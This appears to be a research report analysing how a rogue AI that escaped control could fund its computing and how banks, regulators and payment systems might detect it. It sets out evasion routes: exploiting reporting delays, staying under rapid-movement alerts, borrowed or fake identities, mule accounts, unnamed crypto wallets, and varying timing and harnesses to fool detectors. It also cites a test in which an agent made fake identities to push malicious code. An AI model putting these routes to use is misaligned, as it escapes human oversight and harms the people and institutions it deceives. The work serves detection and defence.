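On 24 November, FinCEN disclosed that someone had got into part of its computer network without permission. It shut down some systems as a precaution, according to a notice on its filing website quoted in Help Net Security's *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* (2026). Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury's FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion* notes that FinCEN had not confirmed that the intrusion caused the failed filings.

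FinCEN issued an order the same day giving institutions that used the automated channel until 30 December to file reports due between 18 November and 29 December. According to Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026), four banking regulators promised the next day not to penalise banks for the delays the order allowed.

A bank that detected something reportable on 19 October would normally have had to report it by 18 November, but under the order its report could arrive as late as 30 December, 72 days after detection. When no suspect had been identified, the longest permitted delay rose from 60 days to 102.

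Many reports probably arrived sooner, because the filing website stayed up. IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* notes that banks still had to monitor transactions. CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* notes that FinCEN's telephone hotline for urgent cases still worked. People whose cases looked routine were most affected, and a rogue AI's account would probably look routine.

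### How much an AI could grow during the delay

If an AI's resources double every *d* days, they grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a delay of *L* days. The table shows this factor for several delays. The 90-day delay assumes three weeks of review, the full 30 days for filing, and five to six weeks before an investigator reads the report.

| Delay | Doubling every 10 days | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every 90 days |
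|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.23 times | 1.07 times | 1.02 times |
| 30 days | 8 times | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 60 days | 64 times | 4 times | 1.59 times |
| 90 days | 512 times | 8 times | 2 times |

An AI that started with one server and doubled every 10 days would have eight servers after a 30-day delay, and its monthly bill would have risen from $17,500 to $140,000. At that rate it would reach the 100 servers of the middle case in a little over two months. If it doubled every 90 days instead, it would take about 20 months.

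Nobody knows how long a rogue AI would take to double its money, because there is no confirmed case to measure. Experiments with AI-run businesses offer little guidance. Luna's shop in San Francisco lost money. Opus 5's average result in the vending machine simulation equals one doubling every 81 days, but the money could not keep doubling because a single vending machine's sales are limited.

### What limits the doubling time

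A simple model shows what growth would depend on. Suppose an AI spends all its income on computing, and each dollar of computing earns *m* dollars, which the AI can spend *T* days later. Its doubling time is then:

*d* = *T* × ln 2 / ln *m*

An AI that earned two dollars for every dollar it spent and waited 30 days for the money would double its funds every 30 days. If it earned only $1.10, doubling would take 218 days. If it earned a dollar or less, its funds would not grow, and small freelance jobs seem to have been close to breaking even in mid-2026.

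Demand for the AI's work limits *m*. In the small case, the AI needs about 88 paid jobs a month at the median freelance price, so after three doublings it would need about 700. To find that many, it would probably have to lower its prices or accept worse jobs, and each dollar of computing would then earn less.

Payment practices limit how short *T* can be. A client has to approve the work before paying for it. Upwork normally holds the fee for a fixed-price job for five days after approval, and card processors often hold a new merchant's first takings for a week or two. These holds cover disputes and refunds, but they would slow a rogue AI's growth even if nobody suspected it. Cutting *T* from 30 days to 10 would make the AI grow three times as fast for the same profit.

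The supply of servers is another limit. An AI with money might find every processor sold out, as SemiAnalysis reported early in 2026. Large cloud companies also restrict how many AI processors a new customer can rent and may ask about the customer's plans before allowing more.

Theft does not fit the model. An AI that stole $2 million in cryptocurrency could immediately pay for more than a month of the middle case, without finding any customers. The victim would also have a strong reason to complain quickly.

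### How speed attracts attention

Banks' monitoring software often has rules on rapid movement, which flag an account when most of the money it receives leaves within a short time. A bank might, for example, flag any account that sends out 90% of a deposit within 48 hours. These rules are meant to catch mule accounts, which criminals try to empty before their victims complain, but they would also flag an AI that spent its income on servers as soon as the money arrived. They would flag many honest businesses too, such as a small builder who pays suppliers on the day a client pays him.

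An AI could avoid the rule by leaving its money in the account for a week, but this would add seven days to *T*. If the AI earned two dollars for every dollar spent, a doubling time of 30 days would become 37, while a doubling time of three days would become ten. The rule therefore slows the fastest growth most, even when the AI evades it.

Sustained growth is also conspicuous in itself. A company that doubled every 30 days would be about 4,000 times its original size after 12 doublings, or just under a year. Start-ups sometimes grow quickly for a few months, so a bank can infer little from one doubling. By the sixth or seventh, however, a reviewer would expect to find investors, staff and press coverage, and could ask the owner why there were none.

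The reporting delay matters most when an AI grows fast, but fast growth also makes an early alert more likely. A slower-growing AI that doubled every 90 days would be only 26% larger after a 30-day delay, but its account might never trigger the alert that starts the reporting process.

### Reasons to be slow

A patient AI might grow slowly to avoid these alerts. It could keep its income and spending within the usual range for a small software company and expand only when a real company might.

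Growing slowly has drawbacks, however. The AI would owe rent on its servers every month whether or not it grew. Each month would also give customers another chance to complain and the developer more time to trace its model. It might lose clients to newer models that did the same work better or more cheaply. For any of these reasons, an AI might prefer to grow fast and accept the risk of an alert.

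A terrorist cell needs a fixed and usually small sum, so it has no need to grow, and it can spread its spending over months. Investigators need the report to arrive before the attack. The Doctor Cell bought its cars in the first half of June 2007 and attacked at the end of the month. Under the present US rule, a bank that became suspicious on 15 June would have until 15 July to file, which is after the attack. The burst of activity before the Nice attack lasted only about two weeks.

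If a bank did become suspicious, a report filed within the 30-day deadline would therefore be more likely to arrive in time for a slow-growing AI than for many terrorist cells. This advantage disappears if the AI plans a harmful act for a particular date and already has the money it needs.

### Instant payments and stablecoins

An ordinary US bank transfer commonly takes a day or two. The Federal Reserve's FedNow service, which opened in 2023, moves money between participating banks within seconds at any hour, and the sender cannot cancel the payment. Such services would help an AI by shortening *T*. They would also let it empty an account at the first sign of trouble, before monitoring software that runs overnight could flag the transfer.

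Stablecoins also move within seconds or minutes, and the holder needs no bank. An AI could pass them through a dozen wallets in an hour. But the largest stablecoin issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze coins at a particular blockchain address. The freeze works in any country, whereas a bank can block only the accounts it holds. The AI could avoid a freeze by exchanging its coins for bitcoin, which has no issuer, before anyone linked the address to the AI.

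US regulators are still writing the rules for issuers. *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) lists a Federal Reserve proposal to implement the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law that requires issuers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

### Holds and freezes

Banks already decide within seconds whether to release some payments. They use software that scores a payment on details such as the amount, the device and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. If the score is high, the bank can block the payment or hold it for a person to check. Banks mostly train this software on past fraud, where a thief uses someone else's account or tricks a customer into paying. An AI that paid its usual hosting firm from its own company's account would not resemble either kind of fraud.

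The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has proposed a different kind of hold. TechCentral (2026) reports that the board wants financial firms to consider requiring human approval for their AI agents' transactions above set amounts, because the risks from such agents can "materialise at great speed". This could stop a firm's own agent from emptying an account overnight, but a bank could apply it to a customer's agent only if it knew the customer was using one.

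Some countries let the authorities stop a payment while they investigate. In Britain, a bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to process it. The agency has seven working days to answer, and a refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend. This process is much faster than waiting for an investigator to find a report. But the bank has to suspect a crime, so an AI that earns its money legally might never trigger it.

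FinCEN's Rapid Response Program is the clearest example of a fast procedure in the United States. It tries to recover money that fraudsters have sent abroad:

1. The victim or the victim's bank files a complaint with law enforcement, giving the number of the account that received the money.
2. Law enforcement refers the case to FinCEN.
3. FinCEN contacts the financial intelligence unit in the country where the money went.
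4. Authorities there use their own powers to stop the money and return it.

FinCEN (2026) reports that its programme for intercepting stolen funds is most likely to succeed if law enforcement hears about the transfer within 72 hours. Since 2015 the programme has helped to stop $1.8 billion. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims reported $362.6 million through it, and foreign partners froze only about half, even though the victims cooperated and the account numbers were known.

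The programme could work against an AI that stole money and sent it abroad, because neither the victim nor FinCEN would need to know that the thief was an AI. It would not affect money that an AI earned lawfully.

A bank can also restrict or close an account without waiting for the authorities. It must not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but it may tell the customer that a delay or restriction might relate to suspected fraud. National Law Review's *SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communication* explains that FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed this in a joint statement of September 2026, and that many banks had assumed they could say less. An honest customer can then clear up a mistake. An AI with all its money in that account could not move it, but if it had accounts at other banks, the notice would give it a reason to empty them that day.

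## How many accounts an AI would use and in whose names

An AI with accounts at several banks could keep operating if it lost one, but it would need a name to open each account under. Members of a terrorist cell mostly use a few accounts of their own. An AI can't do this, because it is not a legal person and so cannot become a bank's customer. It would have to rely on a human helper, a company, a mule account or a false identity, or use cryptocurrency, which it could hold without giving a name.

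### Terrorists who bank under their own names

The 19 hijackers of September 2001 left unusually complete bank records. They had 35 U.S. bank accounts, just under two per man, and 14 of these were at one bank, SunTrust, according to CBS News' *Hijackers Had 35 U.S. Bank Accounts*. All the hijackers opened accounts in their own names with passports and other identity documents, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*. The Commission's staff found no evidence for an FBI official's earlier claim that the hijackers had made up Social Security numbers.

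The banks therefore knew who their customers were but attached no significance to the names. The US government, however, had reason to believe that two of them, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were al-Qaida operatives in the country. The 9/11 Commission's *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States* argues that the government could have found both men if it had learned in August 2001 of their accounts at small New Jersey banks. They were using their debit cards to pay for hotel rooms, and on 27 August al-Hazmi also used his to buy plane tickets for himself and his brother, another hijacker.

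Investigators looking for a rogue AI would have no such name to give the banks.

### Borrowed names

A helper who knowingly opens an account for an AI is a real person with real documents, and so passes the identity check. The bank may later notice that the payments do not fit the customer, for instance if a retired teacher starts renting servers. It can then give police the helper's name and address.

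A company suits large payments better. It has a date of incorporation, a registered address and named directors. Banks also ask which people own or control it, so the records still name a human being. A reviewer might find that the company is two months old, or that its only director is also a director of 60 others. Some honest companies fit that description too, because firms that set up companies for clients sometimes provide a director.

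A mule account usually has a history of ordinary use. Its owner may have used it for wages and groceries for three years before money starts to arrive from strangers and leave within hours. Banks' rules on rapid movement of money are meant to catch that change. The mule may know as little about the AI as any other hired helper.

An agent might also use the account of the person it works for, as Alice's agent did. Alice would be more likely than her bank to notice, because she would see the charge on her statement.

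People who design controls for lawful agents want to make the responsible person easier to identify. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks to establish who operates an agent, which accounts it can use, how much it may spend and which legal person stands behind it. These checks would fill a gap described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which is that a firm approached by a customer's agent does not know who the customer is or whether the customer authorised the agent. But the checks apply to software that presents itself as an agent, whereas a rogue AI with a borrowed account would present itself as the account's owner.

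### AI and identity checks

If an AI uses a false identity, police have no account holder to question. The bank sees a new customer with no earlier accounts or loans, and can compare the customer's documents with those of other applicants.

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI models could fool a simple, simulated identity check with a fabricated identity card and a matching photograph. The test was part of AISI's *RepliBench*, which set models 20 kinds of task that an AI might need to perform to copy itself across the internet. The models failed the identity check completely, although they were good at using cloud providers' websites and making cryptocurrency payments. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers". It expected models to do better soon, because image generators had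 improved since the tests.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 kinds of task. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. The combined score does not show whether either model could pass the identity check. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. Models have improved considerably since early 2025, so their failure then is weak evidence about what they can do in late 2026.

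Real banks have stricter checks than the simulated one, but criminals already use AI to get past some of them. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, also from December 2025, describes a country where criminals combined stolen personal details with their own to create "hybrid" identities and opened bank accounts with them. They got past the checks using deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, video or audio. Police there recommended better "liveness checks", which test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

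FATF also outlines a scheme in which AI agents recruit and manage the owners of hundreds of mule accounts and launder millions of dollars a month through them. Several of the paper's scenarios come from real cases, but people direct the schemes in all of them, so they are evidence that the methods exist but not that an AI has used them for its own ends.

In at least one test, an agent invented identities without being told to. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that the agent created several fake people online to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer rejected. These were website accounts, which are much easier to open than bank accounts, and the test ran without the developers' usual cybersecurity filters.

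### Wallets that ask for no name

A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a pair of linked codes. The public code determines the address that receives money, and the private code authorises payments from it. Software can generate a pair instantly without anyone's approval, so an AI could have thousands of wallets at almost no cost.

AI agents already have wallets. Marino and Juels mention Terminal of Truths, an agent that promoted a joke cryptocurrency in its wallet until the holding was worth more than $1 million. According to *SoK*, the x402 payment system lets an agent pay for data or computing power as part of an ordinary web request, without human authorisation.

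A wallet has no name attached to it, but its payment history is usually easier to study than a bank customer's because most blockchains are public. Analysts can also group wallets by who controls them. For example, when several bitcoin addresses fund a single payment, the same party usually controls all of them. However, Marino and Juels warn that it may be hard to tell from the record whether that party is a person or an AI agent.

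People usually have to give a name when they exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Exchanges, and firms that keep customers' private codes, often have to check identities, so an AI that wanted dollars would face much the same obstacle as at a bank. Marino and Juels point out that the spread of stablecoins may reduce the need to convert to ordinary money. An AI that both earned and spent stablecoins might never have to give a name, but it could deal only with clients and suppliers who accepted them.

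### The arithmetic of many accounts

Suppose that monitoring software flags each of an AI's accounts with probability *p* over a certain period. Each account then escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the accounts are independent of one another, all *N* of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one flag is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table shows the results for *p* = 0.1%. The last column divides the monthly bill of the middle case, $1.75 million, equally among the accounts.

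| Accounts | Chance of at least one flag | Expected number of flags | Monthly spending per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.005 | $350,000 |
| 35 | 3.4% | 0.035 | $50,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | $17,500 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 | $1,750 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 | $350 |

A terrorist cell with five accounts would probably escape detection, while an AI with 5,000 would almost certainly have at least one flagged. But an AI might not need many accounts, because a single company could plausibly pay all the costs in the small case and perhaps in the middle case.

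Account holders would also want payment. If 5,000 holders each asked for $100 a month, the AI would pay $500,000 a month, about 29 times the running cost of the small case and more than a quarter of that of the middle case. The 9/11 Commission observes that for human launderers, too, splitting money among dozens of accounts is less risky but considerably slower and more expensive. An AI could use thousands of accounts more cheaply if it had thousands of copies, each using the account of a different unwitting owner.

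The formula probably overstates the risk to an AI with many accounts, partly because the accounts would not be independent. One AI would tend to run all its accounts in similar ways, so a rule that missed one might miss the rest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the bank's rules cannot detect the AI's habits, and a 50% chance that they flag each account with probability 0.2%. The average is still 0.1% per account, but the chance of at least one flag among 5,000 accounts falls from 99.3% to about 50%. If the rules would flag either every account or none, at the same average, the chance is only 0.1% regardless of the number of accounts.

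A bank may also flag an account without pursuing the matter further. In June 2001, a SunTrust branch refused to cash a $2,180 cheque for the hijacker Marwan al-Shehhi because he had shown documents with different addresses and his signature did not seem to match the bank's copy. According to the 9/11 Commission, the bank told its other branches to watch the account for possible fraud but never considered reporting him to the government. Reviewers could easily dismiss a flag on an AI's account that spends $350 a month. If they pursued only one in 100 of these flags, the effective value of *p* would be 0.001%, and the chance of catching at least one of 5,000 accounts would be 4.9%.

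The table also keeps *p* fixed while the spending in each account falls by a factor of 1,000, which is unrealistic for any rule that depends on amounts. If *p* fell in proportion to the spending, 5,000 accounts would carry the same 0.5% risk as five.

Some risks, however, do not fall when each account handles less money. A bank checks the customer's identity whether the account will handle $350 or $350,000, and any helper who knows about the scheme might talk. If each helper had a 1% chance of going to the police within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is 4.9% with five helpers and 99.3% with 500. These figures also assume independence, which is more plausible for people who have never met than for accounts run by the same software.

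### How banks group accounts

Banks can undo some of the effect of splitting by grouping accounts. Their software links accounts that share details, such as a device, postal address, phone number or unusual payee, and examines each linked set as a whole. If it links 200 accounts that each spend $350 a month, a reviewer sees a group that spends $70,000 a month. Unlike following links from a seed, grouping does not require an initial suspect, because the software can search all of a bank's accounts for odd sets.

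Some shared details are much more informative than others. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for 40 customers with different surnames and home towns to log in from the same phone. But a shared address may belong to a student residence, or to an accountant who receives post for 50 small companies. As with links from a seed, a shared payee means little if the payee has many customers.

FATF's list of warning signs includes different parties using one device, coordinated activity, rapid payments to newly opened accounts, and internet addresses that do not fit the customer's profile. FATF also describes a bank that noticed odd payments at a company and asked for pictures of the company's premises. Image-analysis software found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from another customer, whom the bank already considered high-risk. An AI that produced paperwork for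 many false companies might repeat itself in the same way.

Timing can link accounts that have nothing else in common. Suppose a million customers each pay a hosting firm once a month at a random minute. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so any two customers have a 1 in 43,200 chance of paying in the same minute. There are about 500 billion pairs of customers, so nearly 12 million pairs would match by chance each month. But the expected number of pairs that match three months in a row is only 0.006, so a bank that found one would have reason to look closer. Real payments are much less random, because suppliers often charge many customers in one batch and people schedule bills for the first of the month, so the bank would have to exclude those payments first.

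The September 2001 hijackers' accounts would have been easy to link. Mohamed Atta and Marwan al-Shehhi had a joint account, and the FBI later noticed that the hijackers had come to banks in groups. But a bank that linked them would have seen several foreign students who knew one another, which is common. A group of accounts run by an AI could look stranger, because the holders might be of different ages, live far apart and have no connection except a device or a payee. In this respect, an AI with many accounts would be easier to find than a terrorist cell.

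An AI could make its accounts harder to link by keeping them separate, but this would take more work and create more chances for mistakes. FATF also expects that criminals could train software on ordinary customers' transactions and use it to generate payments that look normal. This would make it harder to group accounts by their payments, but it would not hide that they share a device.

### Sharing data between banks

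A bank can group only the accounts it holds. If an AI spread 5,000 accounts evenly over 50 banks, each bank would have 100 of them. If monitoring flagged five at random, the chance that all five were at different banks would be about four in five. In that case, each of the five banks would see one slightly odd customer, and no one would connect the five unless the banks shared what they knew or all reported to the financial intelligence unit.

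US banks can already share some suspicions under section 314(b). Singapore's central bank launched a platform for this purpose, COSMIC, with six large banks in April 2024. Banks take part voluntarily (Devaraj and Wong, 2024, *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*). The financial intelligence unit can also see and use the information, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023 establishing platform to facilitate sharing*.

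COSMIC initially covered the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation. The first is the most relevant to a rogue AI, since a company is its most plausible cover for large payments. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that the platform has helped banks identify suspicious networks and close a significant number of accounts. Over the next two years, the central bank will extend the platform to more banks and more types of financial crime.

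The platform is for customers who already show signs of possible crime. It could bring together five flagged accounts at five banks, but it would not reveal the other 4,995 unless investigators could trace them from those five. Sharing can also spread one bank's mistake, so an innocent customer might lose accounts at several banks. Fintech News Singapore notes that the central bank wants to avoid "undue de-risking", in which banks drop customers merely because they seem risky.

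A payment system that carries transfers between many banks could look for suspicious groups of accounts before any single bank noticed one. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, tested this idea with the Bank of England in *Project Hertha* (2025). BIS reports using 1.8 million simulated bank accounts and 308 million simulated transactions, which an AI model generated to resemble one country's retail payments.

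Electronic Payments International reports that analysing payments across the whole system helped identify 12% more illicit accounts, with a 26% improvement for previously unknown patterns of crime. The Paypers' *BIS and BoE test AI to spot financial crime in retail payments* adds that the method worked best on complex schemes involving several banks. For some schemes it doubled the precision, the share of flagged accounts that are illicit.

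The gains might be smaller with real payments, because simulated criminals may be more predictable than real ones. A working system would also raise legal and practical questions about who may analyse an entire country's payments. The Paypers reports that the software performs best when its developers train it on confirmed past cases, and there are none involving rogue AI. The developers could train it on mule networks instead, which might help to find an AI that moved its money through many mules, but probably not one that paid all its bills from a single company account.

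## Whether machine behaviour would give an AI away

If an AI paid all its bills from one company account, a bank could not find it by looking for a group of accounts. But software would still be running that account, and software does not usually type, click or keep hours as people do. A bank that could reliably recognise software might therefore notice an AI whose spending, income and contacts all looked ordinary. This method would not expose terrorist cells, because their members give payment instructions themselves. It would be less useful for finding an AI if many honest customers also let software run their accounts, and in 2026 banks found that some already did.

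### Timing and hours

One sign of software is regular timing. Burstiness measures how evenly a series of actions is spaced:

*B* = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the mean gap between actions and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly even spacing gives −1, and actions at purely random moments give about 0. The value approaches 1 when long silences separate short bursts.

Suppose a program checks an account about once an hour, with a mean gap of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Its burstiness is −57/63, or about −0.9. Now suppose a person takes ten actions in quick succession, waits ten hours and repeats the pattern. Nine of every ten gaps are close to zero and the tenth is 600 minutes, so the mean is still 60 minutes, and a bank that only counted actions would see no difference between the person and the program. But the person's standard deviation is 180 minutes,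 which gives a burstiness of 0.5.

A low score is weak evidence of an AI, however, because many ordinary payments follow a schedule. Rent paid on the first of every month has gaps of 28 to 31 days and a burstiness of about −0.94, which makes it more regular than the hourly program. Payrolls, subscriptions and loan repayments are similarly regular. A bank could ignore scheduled payments, but it would then miss much of an AI's spending, since hosting firms often charge a stored card on dates they choose.

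An AI also does not have to act at fixed intervals. A simple script runs on a timer, but an agent built on a language model can respond to events, such as a client's email or a new invoice. Its timing would then partly follow the habits of the people it dealt with. It could also add random delays, or do its banking in one sitting as a person would.

Activity at all hours is a similarly limited sign. If an AI logged in 30 times a month at random moments, the chance that none of the logins would fall between midnight and six in the morning is about 1 in 5,600. Night-time logins would soon look odd on an account supposedly held by an office worker, though less so on one held by a night nurse or an exporter with customers in Asia. But an AI could easily limit its banking to office hours, because its servers could keep doing other work through the night.

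### Recognising agents in a browser

Login sessions contain more detail than payment records. A bank's website can record the customer's device, browser and internet address, and how the customer types and moves the mouse.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how well such details separate people from AI agents. They built a website on which seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The agents did not move the mouse between clicks, so the pointer jumped straight to its target. Some agents pasted text or filled in a whole field at once, and those that pressed keys averaged less than ten milliseconds between keystrokes. The students' gaps between keystrokes were much longer and varied more.

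The researchers then trained software to label each session as human or as one of the seven agents. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with missed cases and false alarms. The score was 0.999 using behaviour alone, 0.82 using browser and device details alone, and 1 using both.

This result is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers held back a fifth of the sessions for testing, including about 109 human ones. Even with no errors in 109 sessions, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 2.7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The uncertainty is probably greater, because each student contributed about ten sessions. On a task that was not in the training data, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but adding browser details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97.

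*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) also examined the visitor's internet address and the message that opens an encrypted connection. The researchers' software classified 99.3% of visits correctly with browser details included and 80.6% without them. Agents that ran in a company's cloud were easy to recognise. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, always reported 13 processor cores and the same screen size. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to separate from the user, because they shared the same internet connection and often the same browser. The human visits all came from the researchers' own machines, so accuracy could be quite different across the many devices that a bank's customers use.

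Attempts at disguise often made the agents easier to detect. One tool identified its browser as an older version, which other details contradicted. But an agent that specially trained software can detect may still get past the defences websites already have. Some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past every defence on the site. Wang and colleagues found that the free tools of Cloudflare, a large internet security company, fully blocked only one of their seven agents, which openly identifies itself.

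Most of these agents were commercial products or public tools that made little effort to pass as human. A rogue AI would have more reason to try. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes typing, mouse paths and window switching as hard for current agents to fake consistently, but notes that newer models already vary their mouse movements.

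Honest customers can look like machines too. A password manager fills in a login form without pressing a key, and someone who dictates text or uses a screen reader may hardly touch the mouse. Many payments also involve no session to examine. A company's accounting system can send instructions directly to its bank, and a hosting firm can charge a stored card without the customer typing anything.

Repeated wording is another possible sign. An AI with several companies might describe them all in similar phrases when applying for accounts. No public test of this on bank records appears to exist, and honest applicants can also ask a chatbot to write their descriptions.

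### Likeness among copies of one model

An AI can easily change when it acts, but may find it harder to change how it makes decisions. If so, copies of one model might still behave alike after learning to look less like machines. A bank that had identified one copy's account could then search for the others.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that machine behaviour can give an AI away. The researchers gave 14 language models questions to research on Wikipedia and products to find on Amazon, and recorded each click, scroll and key press. Their software could often identify the model from these records alone. The F1 score was 0.96 for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks and 0.45 for the least recognisable on another, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

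Timing was the most useful clue, and random delays between actions made the software much less accurate. Accuracy largely recovered once the researchers retrained the software on delayed sessions, because it then relied more on other habits, such as how widely a model spread its clicks over the page and what share of them were on links. Accuracy also fell when the researchers told every model to browse in the same way, and again recovered after retraining. On one shopping task, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining.

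A larger change was to replace the harness, the software that connects a model to a browser. When the researchers trained the method on one harness and tested it on another, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Training on both restored the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. An AI that gave each copy a different harness could therefore hide the likeness between them, at least until investigators had examples from each harness. The method also needs many recorded events. The average score was 0.27 after ten events and 0.72 after 100, and a customer who logs in to pay one bill may produce only a few dozen.

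Even if the method worked on a bank's website, which nobody appears to have tested, it would identify the model rather than its aims. A rogue copy of a popular model would look like any honest customer's agent using the same model and harness. A match would be much more useful if the developer had never released the escaped model, since no customer should be using it. The bank would then need sample sessions from the developer, because recognising a model the software has never seen is much harder. The researchers' software did better than chance at this for most models, but for one model it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

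### AI agents in bank accounts in October 2026

On 22 October 2026, the news site Axios reported that large US banks had found AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In a follow-up the next day, *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, Mills (2026) explained that this was mainly because customers had given agents their login details. Some agents appeared to have done things their users had not asked for. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* describes one that phoned a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder.

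Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* says the claim that AI agents acted independently rests on unnamed sources at banks, and Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* notes that the Axios report did not establish any financial losses.

Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports a senior bank official's remark that banks have difficulty telling agents authorised by customers from agents that have gone rogue. Banks' use of "rogue" can include a customer's own agent that exceeds its instructions. That customer can see the account and complain, but a rogue AI using a front company's account would have no such overseer.

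According to Mills, banks want customers to know that they have seen no rogue agents and no evidence of a hack affecting customers' money. The official's remark weakens that assurance, because a bank that cannot tell rogue agents from other agents could have a rogue one among its customers and still truthfully say that it had not seen any.

Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, had raised the same problem in June. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his.

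### How the banks responded

Several banks had begun to restrict agents after Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse and before the Axios report. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes what four institutions did between 13 and 20 October. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup said they do not allow outside agents to log in as customers. The broker Charles Schwab said it blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. These three either allow agents to read some account data through approved services or are developing a way to do so.

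Wells Fargo's new terms, effective from 24 November, let customers use agents at their own risk and treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan's terms from January 2027 similarly treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own if the customer gave the agent access.

Schwab's figure shows that a firm can recognise at least some agents, but not how many it misses. A bank can only block the agents it notices, so blocking would do little to stop a rogue AI that had learned to pass as a person.

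Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's savings from an account that pays 0.1% to one that pays 3.3% or more, and National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accepted that sharing passwords may break banks' rules but objected to treating customer-authorised agents as cyberattacks. He argued that banks should let customers grant, limit and withdraw an agent's access.

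### How lawful agents weaken the signal

Some financial companies already allow transactions by AI agents. American Banker reports that the brokerage Robinhood began letting agents trade and introduced a credit card for them in May 2026, and that Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card payments. Its article *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that agents will account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online shopping by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the total. The consultancy Bain expects $300 billion to $500 billion. Actual spending by agents could be much lower than these forecasts.

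The same article reports a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, in which 52% of banks said they could not tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% of all organisations surveyed. Darwinium has an interest in finding this problem, but the result is consistent with what the bank official told Axios.

If more honest customers used AI agents, signs of automation would be weaker evidence of a rogue AI, even if banks detected those signs just as reliably. Suppose a bank's software detects them in 90% of accounts run by any AI, lawful or rogue, and in 1% of accounts that people run by hand. If no honest customers used agents, the signs would be 90 times as common in rogue AIs' accounts as in honest ones. If 20% of honest customers used agents, the signs would appear in nearly 19% of honest accounts, and would be only about five times as common in rogue AIs' accounts.

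### Registering agents and their principals

If software in an account is normal, a bank has to ask who is responsible for it, which Know Your Agent checks are meant to establish. Meena Athinathan of the consultancy Cognizant, who spoke on the same panel as Ward, said a bank should confirm four things: that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did.

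In practice, registration could work as follows:

1. A customer who has passed the bank's identity check registers an agent and sets limits on what it may do.
2. The bank gives the agent its own digital key, so that it never needs the customer's password.
3. The agent signs each instruction with the key, and the bank checks the signature and the limits before it acts.
4. The bank records the instruction under both names, and either the customer or the bank can cancel the key.

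Parts of this system already exist. Ward noted that corporate treasury systems give software limited authority to move money, and that they log what it does. Robinhood holds an agent's money in a separate account, with spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. A method called Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its web requests, and Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy so that companies can tell when an agent is acting for a customer.

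*Agent-to-Agent Finance* explains why a single signature may not be enough. An agent may rely on a model from one company, data from another and a wallet from a third, and may pass part of the task to a second agent. Someone then has to check whether every important step stayed within the principal's instructions. A bank that sees only the last step, the payment, cannot do this without records from the other steps.

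Registration could also make the signs of automation somewhat useful again, because a bank could exclude registered agents and look for software operating the remaining accounts. The table continues the earlier example and assumes that the rogue AI does not register.

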